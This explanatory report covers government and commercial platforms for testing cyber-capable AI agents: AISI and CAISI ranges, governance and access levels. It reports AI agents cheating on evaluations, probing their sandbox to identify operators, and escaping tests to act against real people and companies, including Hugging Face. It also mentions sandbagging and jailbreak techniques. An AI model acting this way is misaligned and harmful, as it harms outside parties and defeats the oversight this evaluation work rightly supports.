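# Secure testing platforms for AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities: who runs them, who uses them and the risks of hosting them

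## What a secure testing platform for cyber-capable AI is

A secure testing platform for cyber-capable AI is a facility where evaluators let an AI system attack computer networks built for the purpose. They want to measure how far the system gets while preventing its actions from reaching anyone outside. The UK government runs such tests through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the United States, a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI does this work. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026.

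The need for a dedicated facility is recent. AISI began testing models in 2023 by asking them questions in a chat window. In 2024, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. By December 2026, two models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network without human help.

### The parts of the platform

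An AI model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line, and lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. The agent issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command.

The test harness is the software around the agent. It supplies the task and the tools, records what the agent does and scores the result. AISI wrote its tests in Inspect, its own free framework. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the layer nearest the model as containing a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling for when the model gets stuck. Official guidance sometimes uses "harness" more broadly. *Securing AI testing environments*, published on the Australian Signals Directorate's website in November 2026, includes the controls, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure,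 so its definition covers nearly the whole platform.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to prevent anything running inside it from affecting anything outside. The agent and its targets run in a sandbox.

The simplest target is a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF). Evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with a weakness, and the agent has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is automatic and depends only on whether the agent returns the right text. AISI has a suite of 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Such tasks test one skill at a time, and *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that they have little realism and limited complexity, and poorly represent how defenders monitor a network.

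A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an attacker has to carry out many connected steps. Companies and armed forces used ranges to train people long before anyone ran an AI agent on one.

The testing platform consists of all of this plus the monitoring, the staff and the access rules. The host is responsible for what happens on the platform, the operator runs the tests day to day, and the developer is the company that trained the model. These may be three organisations or one.

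Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights, as the Beijing company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in 2026. Others keep them closed and let customers use the model over a network. An evaluator can test a closed model over the network too, without holding the weights. If the weights are stored on the testing platform, its operator also has to protect them from thieves and foreign governments.

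### Why evaluators reduce the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, and they add filters and classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers. These safeguards make a failed test hard to interpret, because the model may have been unable to carry out the attack or may have refused to try. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that closed US models were tested with safeguards disabled to reduce refusals and measure maximal capability.

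A government that wants to know the worst case also needs to measure what a model can do without safeguards, because attackers can sometimes get past them. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards across many requests. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting exploits when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to.

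That figure does not measure what an ordinary user can get from the public version of a model, as AISI points out about its own results. Reducing safeguards also removes a barrier between the agent and real harm. *Securing AI testing environments* classes such tests as higher-risk work, along with tests that give an agent credentials or network access. It cautions against relying on prompts or built-in safeguards alone, so the platform has to contain the agent.

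### One test from start to score

Evaluators begin with a path to harm that worries them and write a task to represent it. In "The Last Ones", AISI's best-known range, that path is the takeover of a company's network by an attacker who already has a way in.

They then build the network. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). Its builders planted weaknesses that form a chain of 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the chain.

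To begin an attempt, the operator starts the range and gives the agent an objective, tools and access to the network. According to The Decoder, the agent has no login credentials and must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. Each attempt also has a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million per attempt. In its tests, the strongest models were still improving when they reached the limit, so a score depends on the limit used.

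While the agent works, the harness logs its commands, the replies and the text the model produces. These logs are too long to read comfortably. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and pick out what needs a closer look.

The 32 steps serve as checkpoints for grading, so an attempt that stalls halfway still earns a partial score, which is useful while most models fail to finish. Software can count the completed steps, but people still have to check the count, because an agent that cheats may score without having done what the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

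Finally, the operator destroys the environment and keeps the logs. Each attempt has to start with the network in the same state, because a stolen password or a running program left over from one attempt would help the next agent. A leftover program might also keep running after everyone thought the test had ended.

### What the results show so far

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 added further results that summer.

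| Model | Reported | Attempts completed | Average steps, of 32 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not stated | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not stated | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | July 2026 | not stated | 11 | UK AISI and CAISI |
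| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Leading US closed models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

With only ten attempts each, the gap between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could be partly luck. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between about 26% and 88%. The average number of steps uses more of the evidence, and its rise from 16 to 28.5 between models is harder to explain by chance.

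The range's design limits what its tests can show. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and there is always a deliberately built route to the end. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no deliberately planted attack route. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents the first results, from December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest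 cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

There are also reasons to discount these results somewhat. The range's machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching and responding, and AISI had to turn off some Windows defences that did not work well in a simulated network. A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access than intended, though still no credentials. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the models can break in from outside, but much better evidence about what they can do once inside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer,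 warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. However, AISI calls the findings a lower bound, since a bigger budget or a human helper could improve on them.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to an AISI remark quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If a government builds only one good range, that range will probably be obsolete within a year.

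### Other facilities with similar names

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets companies try out a new product under supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act provides for such sandboxes. They don't require an isolated computer, and a company could take part in one without running any attacks.

Some government sandboxes are for developing AI applications. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, offers agencies a Federal AI Sandbox with 248 Nvidia H100 processors. MITRE's *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how agencies use it to train and try out their own applications, for instance in weather modelling or benefits delivery. The sandbox is approved for sensitive information, so its security largely consists of protecting data from outsiders. A platform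 for cyber-capable agents needs that protection too, but it must also prevent the agents from harming people and systems outside it.

A malware sandbox is a closer comparison. Analysts run a suspicious file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and stays inactive if it finds them. But ordinary malware follows instructions written beforehand, whereas an AI agent can examine an unfamiliar system and write new code for it.

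Training ranges share the most equipment with a testing platform. In the 2025 Cyber Fortress exercise, which the cloud company AWS supported, teams from agencies and utilities practised keeping an energy system running under attack. The organisers of such an event can brief the participants, and anyone who strays outside the range can be traced by name and employer. The distinction between training ranges and testing platforms is becoming less clear, though. The training company Hack The Box now sells a range on which people and AI agents compete side by side, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Whether this counts as a secure testing platform depends on which agents its customers bring and how well it contains them, since an agent that can manage only simple one-step challenges needs little containment.

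A developer's own evaluation cluster is harder to classify. It may have the same harness, similar ranges and the same models with their safeguards off. It may even be more secure than an outside tester's facility. OpenAI, for example, has said it will give its third-party testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. The cluster is a testing platform on any technical definition and needs the same containment, but it isn't independent. AISI argues that outside evaluators can check a company's claims without its conflicts of interest, and that state bodies can bring in national-security knowledge. These are reasons for a government to have its own platform, but they have no bearing on how dangerous a given test is.

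### An agent that can study the platform, and a target that has to be realistic

Evaluators of cyber-capable agents want to measure how well an agent finds weaknesses that a network's builders overlooked. The agent can use the same skill against the testing platform, so evaluators cannot assume that it will attack only the target.

In April 2026 AISI reported on an open-source agent, OpenClaw, that it had placed in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the research. Later, over two weeks, staff asked several leading models to look for problems in a staging version of the same platform (a copy for trying out changes), which led AISI to find and fix several real issues. An agent under test could also look for problems without being asked,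 and in several incidents in 2026 agents under test went on to act against real systems.

Tests soon stop being informative if the environment is kept small, plain and sealed as a precaution. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI expects that ranges without defences will also stop distinguishing the strongest models from one another. Even Zero Energy lacks the cloud services, real users and accumulated old equipment found in most real networks.

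Closing that gap means adding software, and each addition gives the operator more to misconfigure. Some of that software, especially cloud services, normally needs internet access, which AISI disabled for every Zero Energy run. AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version and to test agents starting from outside and from inside the simulated network.

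## Who could operate the platform

Realistic ranges and strong isolation take money and skilled staff, and a platform is of little use unless developers allow tests of their newest models. Governments have tried several ways of combining the money, staff and model access. These arrangements differ in who owns the machines, who supplies the model, who can stop a run, who sees the results and who pays. A test becomes less independent as the developer takes on more of these roles.

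### A public institute that runs its own tests

AISI comes closest to doing everything itself. It operates its own research platform, writes its own harness and builds its ranges, sometimes with outside help. But it relies on developers for the models, which they provide before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI can't require developers to provide a model, so its access depends on their continued cooperation.

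AISI can stop its own tests. In the summer of 2026, it paused its highest-risk evaluations after agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people outside their task. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) announced that AISI could resume most of the work, having tightened its security with support from the NCSC. A developer that serves its model over a network can also end a run by cutting off access.

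Developers see AISI's findings, and often the public does too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Taxpayers fund AISI. *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, from the Greek news site Reporter.gr, reports that the government allocated £240 million to AISI in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million.

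AISI is independent of the companies but not of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. Transformer counts these ties as a strength because they give AISI, which has no regulatory powers, some influence over people who have them. The same ties could make it harder for AISI to report findings that embarrass ministers.

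### CAISSI and its agreements with developers

The United States divides the work between an intelligence agency and a civilian centre, CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. In return it would advise the companies on making their models safer.

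In May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities, so all five major US developers took part. Evaluators from other agencies can join through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities.

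All of this is voluntary, and the government might need a new law to make it compulsory. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered three statutes that a president might use and quickly dismissed two of them. The third, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets a president prioritise defence contracts, subsidise critical production and collect information from industry. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order that required tests of AI models, but President Trump later rescinded the order. Ball and Frazier argue that the power to collect information doesn't extend to forcing a company to hand over a model, because it covers things like testimony, books and records and is meant for finding weak points in supply chains.

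### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order kept participation voluntary. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to do two things.

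One task was to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and the CISA director. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

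The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government could have access more than a month before the public does.

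In return, the order promises developers confidentiality, cybersecurity, precautions against insiders, protection of intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. But it also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under a contract or some other law.

The order grants the government "access", which could mean querying a model on the developer's machines or holding a copy of its weights. It does not say who can stop a test run. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark.

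The order gives no agency the power to delay a release. It states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer could therefore release a model the day after it scored far above the threshold.

However, the government has blocked models by other means. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* adds that federal purchasing, research funding and classified contracts could leave leading developers with little commercial choice but to take part. So the government made its decisions about these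 models largely outside the formal testing process, which has no consequences attached to it.

### The framework since August 2026

A White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by its August deadline. The official would not say how the government will disclose results, which metrics it will use or when the framework takes effect, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The document is secret. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials to discuss it, but the White House announced no agreement afterwards. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* also reports no confirmed participants.

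According to Politico's reporting, as summarised by Campus Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and commented on it jointly. They asked to remain free to run A/B tests (side-by-side comparisons of versions) during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which is a large gap because the open-weight Kimi K3 has already completed one of AISI's ranges. CAISI tested Kimi K3 anyway, so the government does some testing of open models outside the framework.

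There is a decent argument for some of the secrecy, since publishing a set of hard offensive tests would help attackers measure and improve their own systems. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* complains that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but it also argues that there is not much to hide yet and that the scheme's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming. The case for secrecy is stronger for the tests than for the rules around them. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The government could answer these questions without revealing any of the tests.

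The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. The NSA also has its own interest in offensive tools. There are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can check whether the government chose the right ones. The federation wants NIST to publish these criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA, and wants outside assessors to examine the evaluations.

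### CAISSI's loss of independence

The civilian centre lost influence as the security agencies gained a role. In June 2026 officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. At least one assessment bearing the centre's name appeared later, the joint one with AISI on Kimi K3 in July.

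Its leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

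The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

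Under this arrangement, developers supply the models, taxpayers pay, and the NSA decides what counts as dangerous. The results go to officials and, "as appropriate" in the order's words, to developers and researchers, but mostly not to the public.

### Contractors, commercial and public

A government or a developer can also pay someone else to run the tests. The best-known commercial case is Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models. It became widely known because, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, it was evaluating the agents in several of the 2026 incidents in which agents reached real companies. Anthropic attributed its own cases to a misconfigured test environment.

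When a developer hires a contractor, the developer supplies the model, pays for the work and normally sees the results first. The contract has to specify whose machines the agent runs on and who may stop it. Responsibility becomes less clear, because each side can assume the other has checked the isolation. A contractor that depends on a few developers for its income also has a reason not to annoy them. If a government hires the same contractor, this conflict of interest mostly disappears, and the government can insist on the right to stop a run itself.

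The public equivalent is a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), an organisation that does long-term research for a government sponsor but is not a government agency. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon designate such centres as third-party assessors. It names one of MITRE's centres, a centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities, technical staff and Pentagon contracts.

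The federation's main argument is that these centres do not depend on payments from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, in an arrangement modelled on FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. The federation concedes that adding an assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the facilities and contracts already exist.

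That seems right for developers. It is less convincing as a check on the NSA, because the centres have working relationships with the agencies that the order put in charge of the benchmark. The federation presents those relationships as an advantage, and they do help in getting started quickly. But an assessor that relies on the Pentagon for its income may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, that its threshold is wrong. Publishing at least a summary of each assessment, or having a civilian agency sponsor the work, would help.

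A national laboratory could also operate the platform. These laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI there from the Commerce Department, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety.

### Evaluators embedded at the developer

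Outside evaluators can also work at the developer's site. The developer then owns the machines, supplies the model and can stop a run at any time. The weights don't have to leave the building. Evaluators on site also get much more access than a public institute connecting remotely, and may be able to see unreleased versions and internal logs and talk to staff who know the model well.

The drawback is that the developer keeps control. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the agency what role remains for government testing if companies are also encouraged to set up their own systems or hire their own evaluators. One answer is for a government to send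 its own staff. It would pay them and receive their findings directly, though the developer would still control the machines.

A developer's own site isn't automatically a safe place for such tests either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that agents in the company's internal cyber evaluations compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Embedded evaluators would have to examine the containment as well as the model, and would need permission to report what they found.

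### Staff, money and machines

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a respectable number for a small centre, but it is weak evidence of depth, since a short set of questions and a long series of runs on a cyber range could each count as one evaluation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. She thought the new agreements might help by giving it more resources (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

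The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer says that AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer includes a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, which brings the American total to about $15 million for 2026. Both ratios imply that AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million, or roughly £66 million.

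Staff quality matters as well as funding. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are widely regarded as among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer also notes that the developers' documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. This probably reflects a real difference in output, though some of the American work may be classified, and classified findings wouldn't appear in a company's documentation.

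The centre has also had to look to outside companies for computing capacity. In February 2026, Hansen reports, NIST published a notice seeking companies that could host and run open-weight models for CAISI. It wanted suppliers that could set up newly released models quickly, show that the models were running correctly, expand capacity at short notice and keep no data from the tests. NIST planned to request quotations in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly award a contract in the second. The government does not need a developer's permission to run an open-weight model, but it still needs computers to run it on, which at that point it intended to rent.

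In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a different component, an evaluation harness, along with a method of building benchmarks. The project is called Mystic Depot. According to ExecutiveGov, the harness has to connect to models from any supplier, run tests of agents and adversarial tests, and produce reports. The benchmarks have to cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. The project is mostly meant to find out which models are useful for military and intelligence missions, so containing a dangerous agent is not its main concern. The request suggests that even the Pentagon, with its large budget, did not have a suitable common harness in early 2026.

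### The dispute over British access

Even a well-funded operator can lose access to models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

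Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the companies were American and the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits that account if American testers had the model first.

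A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, while the British government publicly played down the request's importance. It isn't certain that the request explains the Mythos 5.1 decision. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, and Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is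 unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it still had access to OpenAI's models at the end of the year.

Commenting on what had happened, Narayan said that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has the best-funded public testing institute in the world but no major developer of its own, and a request from one White House office was enough to put the institute's work in doubt. Any other government that builds a platform without a domestic developer would probably face the same risk. It could reduce that risk by signing agreements with developers in several countries and by keeping the ability to test open-weight models, which it can do without anyone's permission.

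### Proposals for a government-run platform

Several American proposals would strengthen public testing, and each covers part of an operating model, but none is a design for a dedicated government-run platform.

Ball and Frazier propose that CAISI use published evaluations to test models that developers voluntarily submit two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would tell CISA, whose director could then release money from an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect themselves. Ball and Frazier don't discuss which machines the tests would run on or how the models would be contained. A month later, the executive order lengthened the voluntary window but gave the central decision to the NSA.

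The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million (the most that a House budget rule allowed) and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. According to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, CAISI could then do slightly more of its current work, and do it slightly better. A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private organisations to audit models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. As Transformer describes it, this bill would make CAISI more a supervisor of testers than an operator.

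Of the proposals, the Federation of American Scientists' is the most concrete about who would operate the platform. It names candidate operators, identifies where their money and facilities would come from, and leaves the final decision to federal agencies. In its October 2026 blueprint, OpenAI calls in general terms for stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before release, but does not name an operator. The Pentagon's Mystic Depot has the most technical detail, but covers only the harness and the benchmarks.

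AISI's practice is a better guide than any of these documents to the remaining questions, such as who may halt a run and what the operator does after an incident. A government could reasonably copy AISI's structure, hire a public research centre that has the secure facilities the government lacks, and send some staff to work inside developers. Combining these arrangements makes sense because they have different weaknesses.

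| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute (AISI) | Good towards developers, although it needs their consent; close to ministers | Strong, with its own ranges and harness | Often tests before release; a safety pause in 2026 held up its riskiest work | Fairly high: publishes results and reported its own incident |
| Civilian centre and intelligence agency (CAISSI and the NSA) | Developers do not control it; the White House increasingly does | Strong but small civilian staff, plus classified knowledge | Up to 30 days per covered model; start date not announced | Low towards the public: secret threshold, few published reports |
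| Commercial contractor (Irregular) | Weak if the developer pays, better if a government does | Specialised | Probably quick to hire | Depends on the contract; blame is easy to shift |
| Federally funded research centre or national laboratory | Good towards developers, weaker towards the sponsoring agency | Strong in security, with secure facilities already in place | Slower, because it adds a step before the decision | To the sponsor; to the public only if it publishes |
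| Evaluators embedded at the developer | Weak: the developer controls access | Potentially the closest view of the model | Probably the fastest, since nothing has to move | Low unless the evaluators can publish freely |

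## Who could use the platform and what happens to the findings

A hardened range with good isolation is expensive, and its operator won't need it every day. Several other groups have reasons to use it. Much of the risk in admitting them is that they could leave with something harmful, such as a working attack, a way past a model's safeguards or a map of somebody's network.

### What each group would do there

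Government evaluators need the most access. To measure the worst case, they need a model with reduced safeguards, its unedited reasoning and enough time to repeat runs. They also end up with records of how they got past each developer's safeguards. Evaluators who test several companies' models could also unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

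Developers could test their models on ranges that they couldn't build themselves, such as ones based on classified knowledge of real attacks. A developer needs its scores and its own model's logs, but it shouldn't see a competitor's results or the design of the range. If it knew the design, it could train its next model on the range, even by accident, and later scores would mean little. In July 2026 NIST (2026) set up a voluntary testbed, AI Technology Evaluation, that deals with this problem by testing models on data that NIST keeps private. It is not a cyber range, as its first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, according to NIST's *FAQs*. A range is harder to keep secret than a set of questions because the agent has to explore it, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, everything the agent reads passes through them. The operator would need a contract that forbids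 training on that text, and new ranges in case a developer breaks the contract.

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and water companies, could bring a copy of their network and see how far an agent gets before and after they change their defences. They need an account of the attack but not access to the model's internals. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Few of these organisations could build a faithful copy alone, and a poor one could give them false reassurance, so the platform would have to lend them engineers. An accurate copy of a hospital's network, together with the agent's log, would amount to instructions for attacking that hospital.

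Academic and independent researchers would check published results and develop better tests. They need lasting access to the same version of a model, since nobody can replicate a result on a model that has changed. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends more money for academics and non-profit groups that study models after release. It also proposes a new federally funded centre with access to training data, algorithms and weights. But universities often have weaker security than government laboratories, and researchers make their careers by publishing.

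Security firms would want to test whether their products detect an AI attacker, or to practise with agents before using them for clients. They need realistic defences and detailed logs. A firm could gain a commercial advantage from techniques it learned at public expense, so the host would have to offer access on equal terms and perhaps require firms to share general lessons.

Allied governments could share the cost of building ranges and check each other's results, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. An ally can do a lot with the results alone, but if it wants to run a closed American model itself, it may need the US government's consent as well as the host's. When the export controls on Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

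### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model text and reads its replies. Even at this level, a developer can provide far more than the public gets: a version without refusal training, the option to switch off filters, saved versions from different points in training, and the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. The reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it.

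Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's calculations. Log-probabilities, for example, show how likely the model was to produce each fragment of text. If a model chooses a particular dangerous command 1% of the time, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of never seeing it, but could calculate its probability directly from the log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access. The evaluator trains the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that prompts don't.

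White-box access lets the evaluator read and change the model's internal values (activations) and choose the objective for further training. The evaluator can also use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. Work on open models suggests that this access can uncover harmful behaviour that questioning misses, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. But as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models.

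Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also gives them more to leak. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Gradients and activations could help someone reconstruct some of the weights. Fine-tuning produces data and methods for getting past safeguards, which would be useful to attackers.

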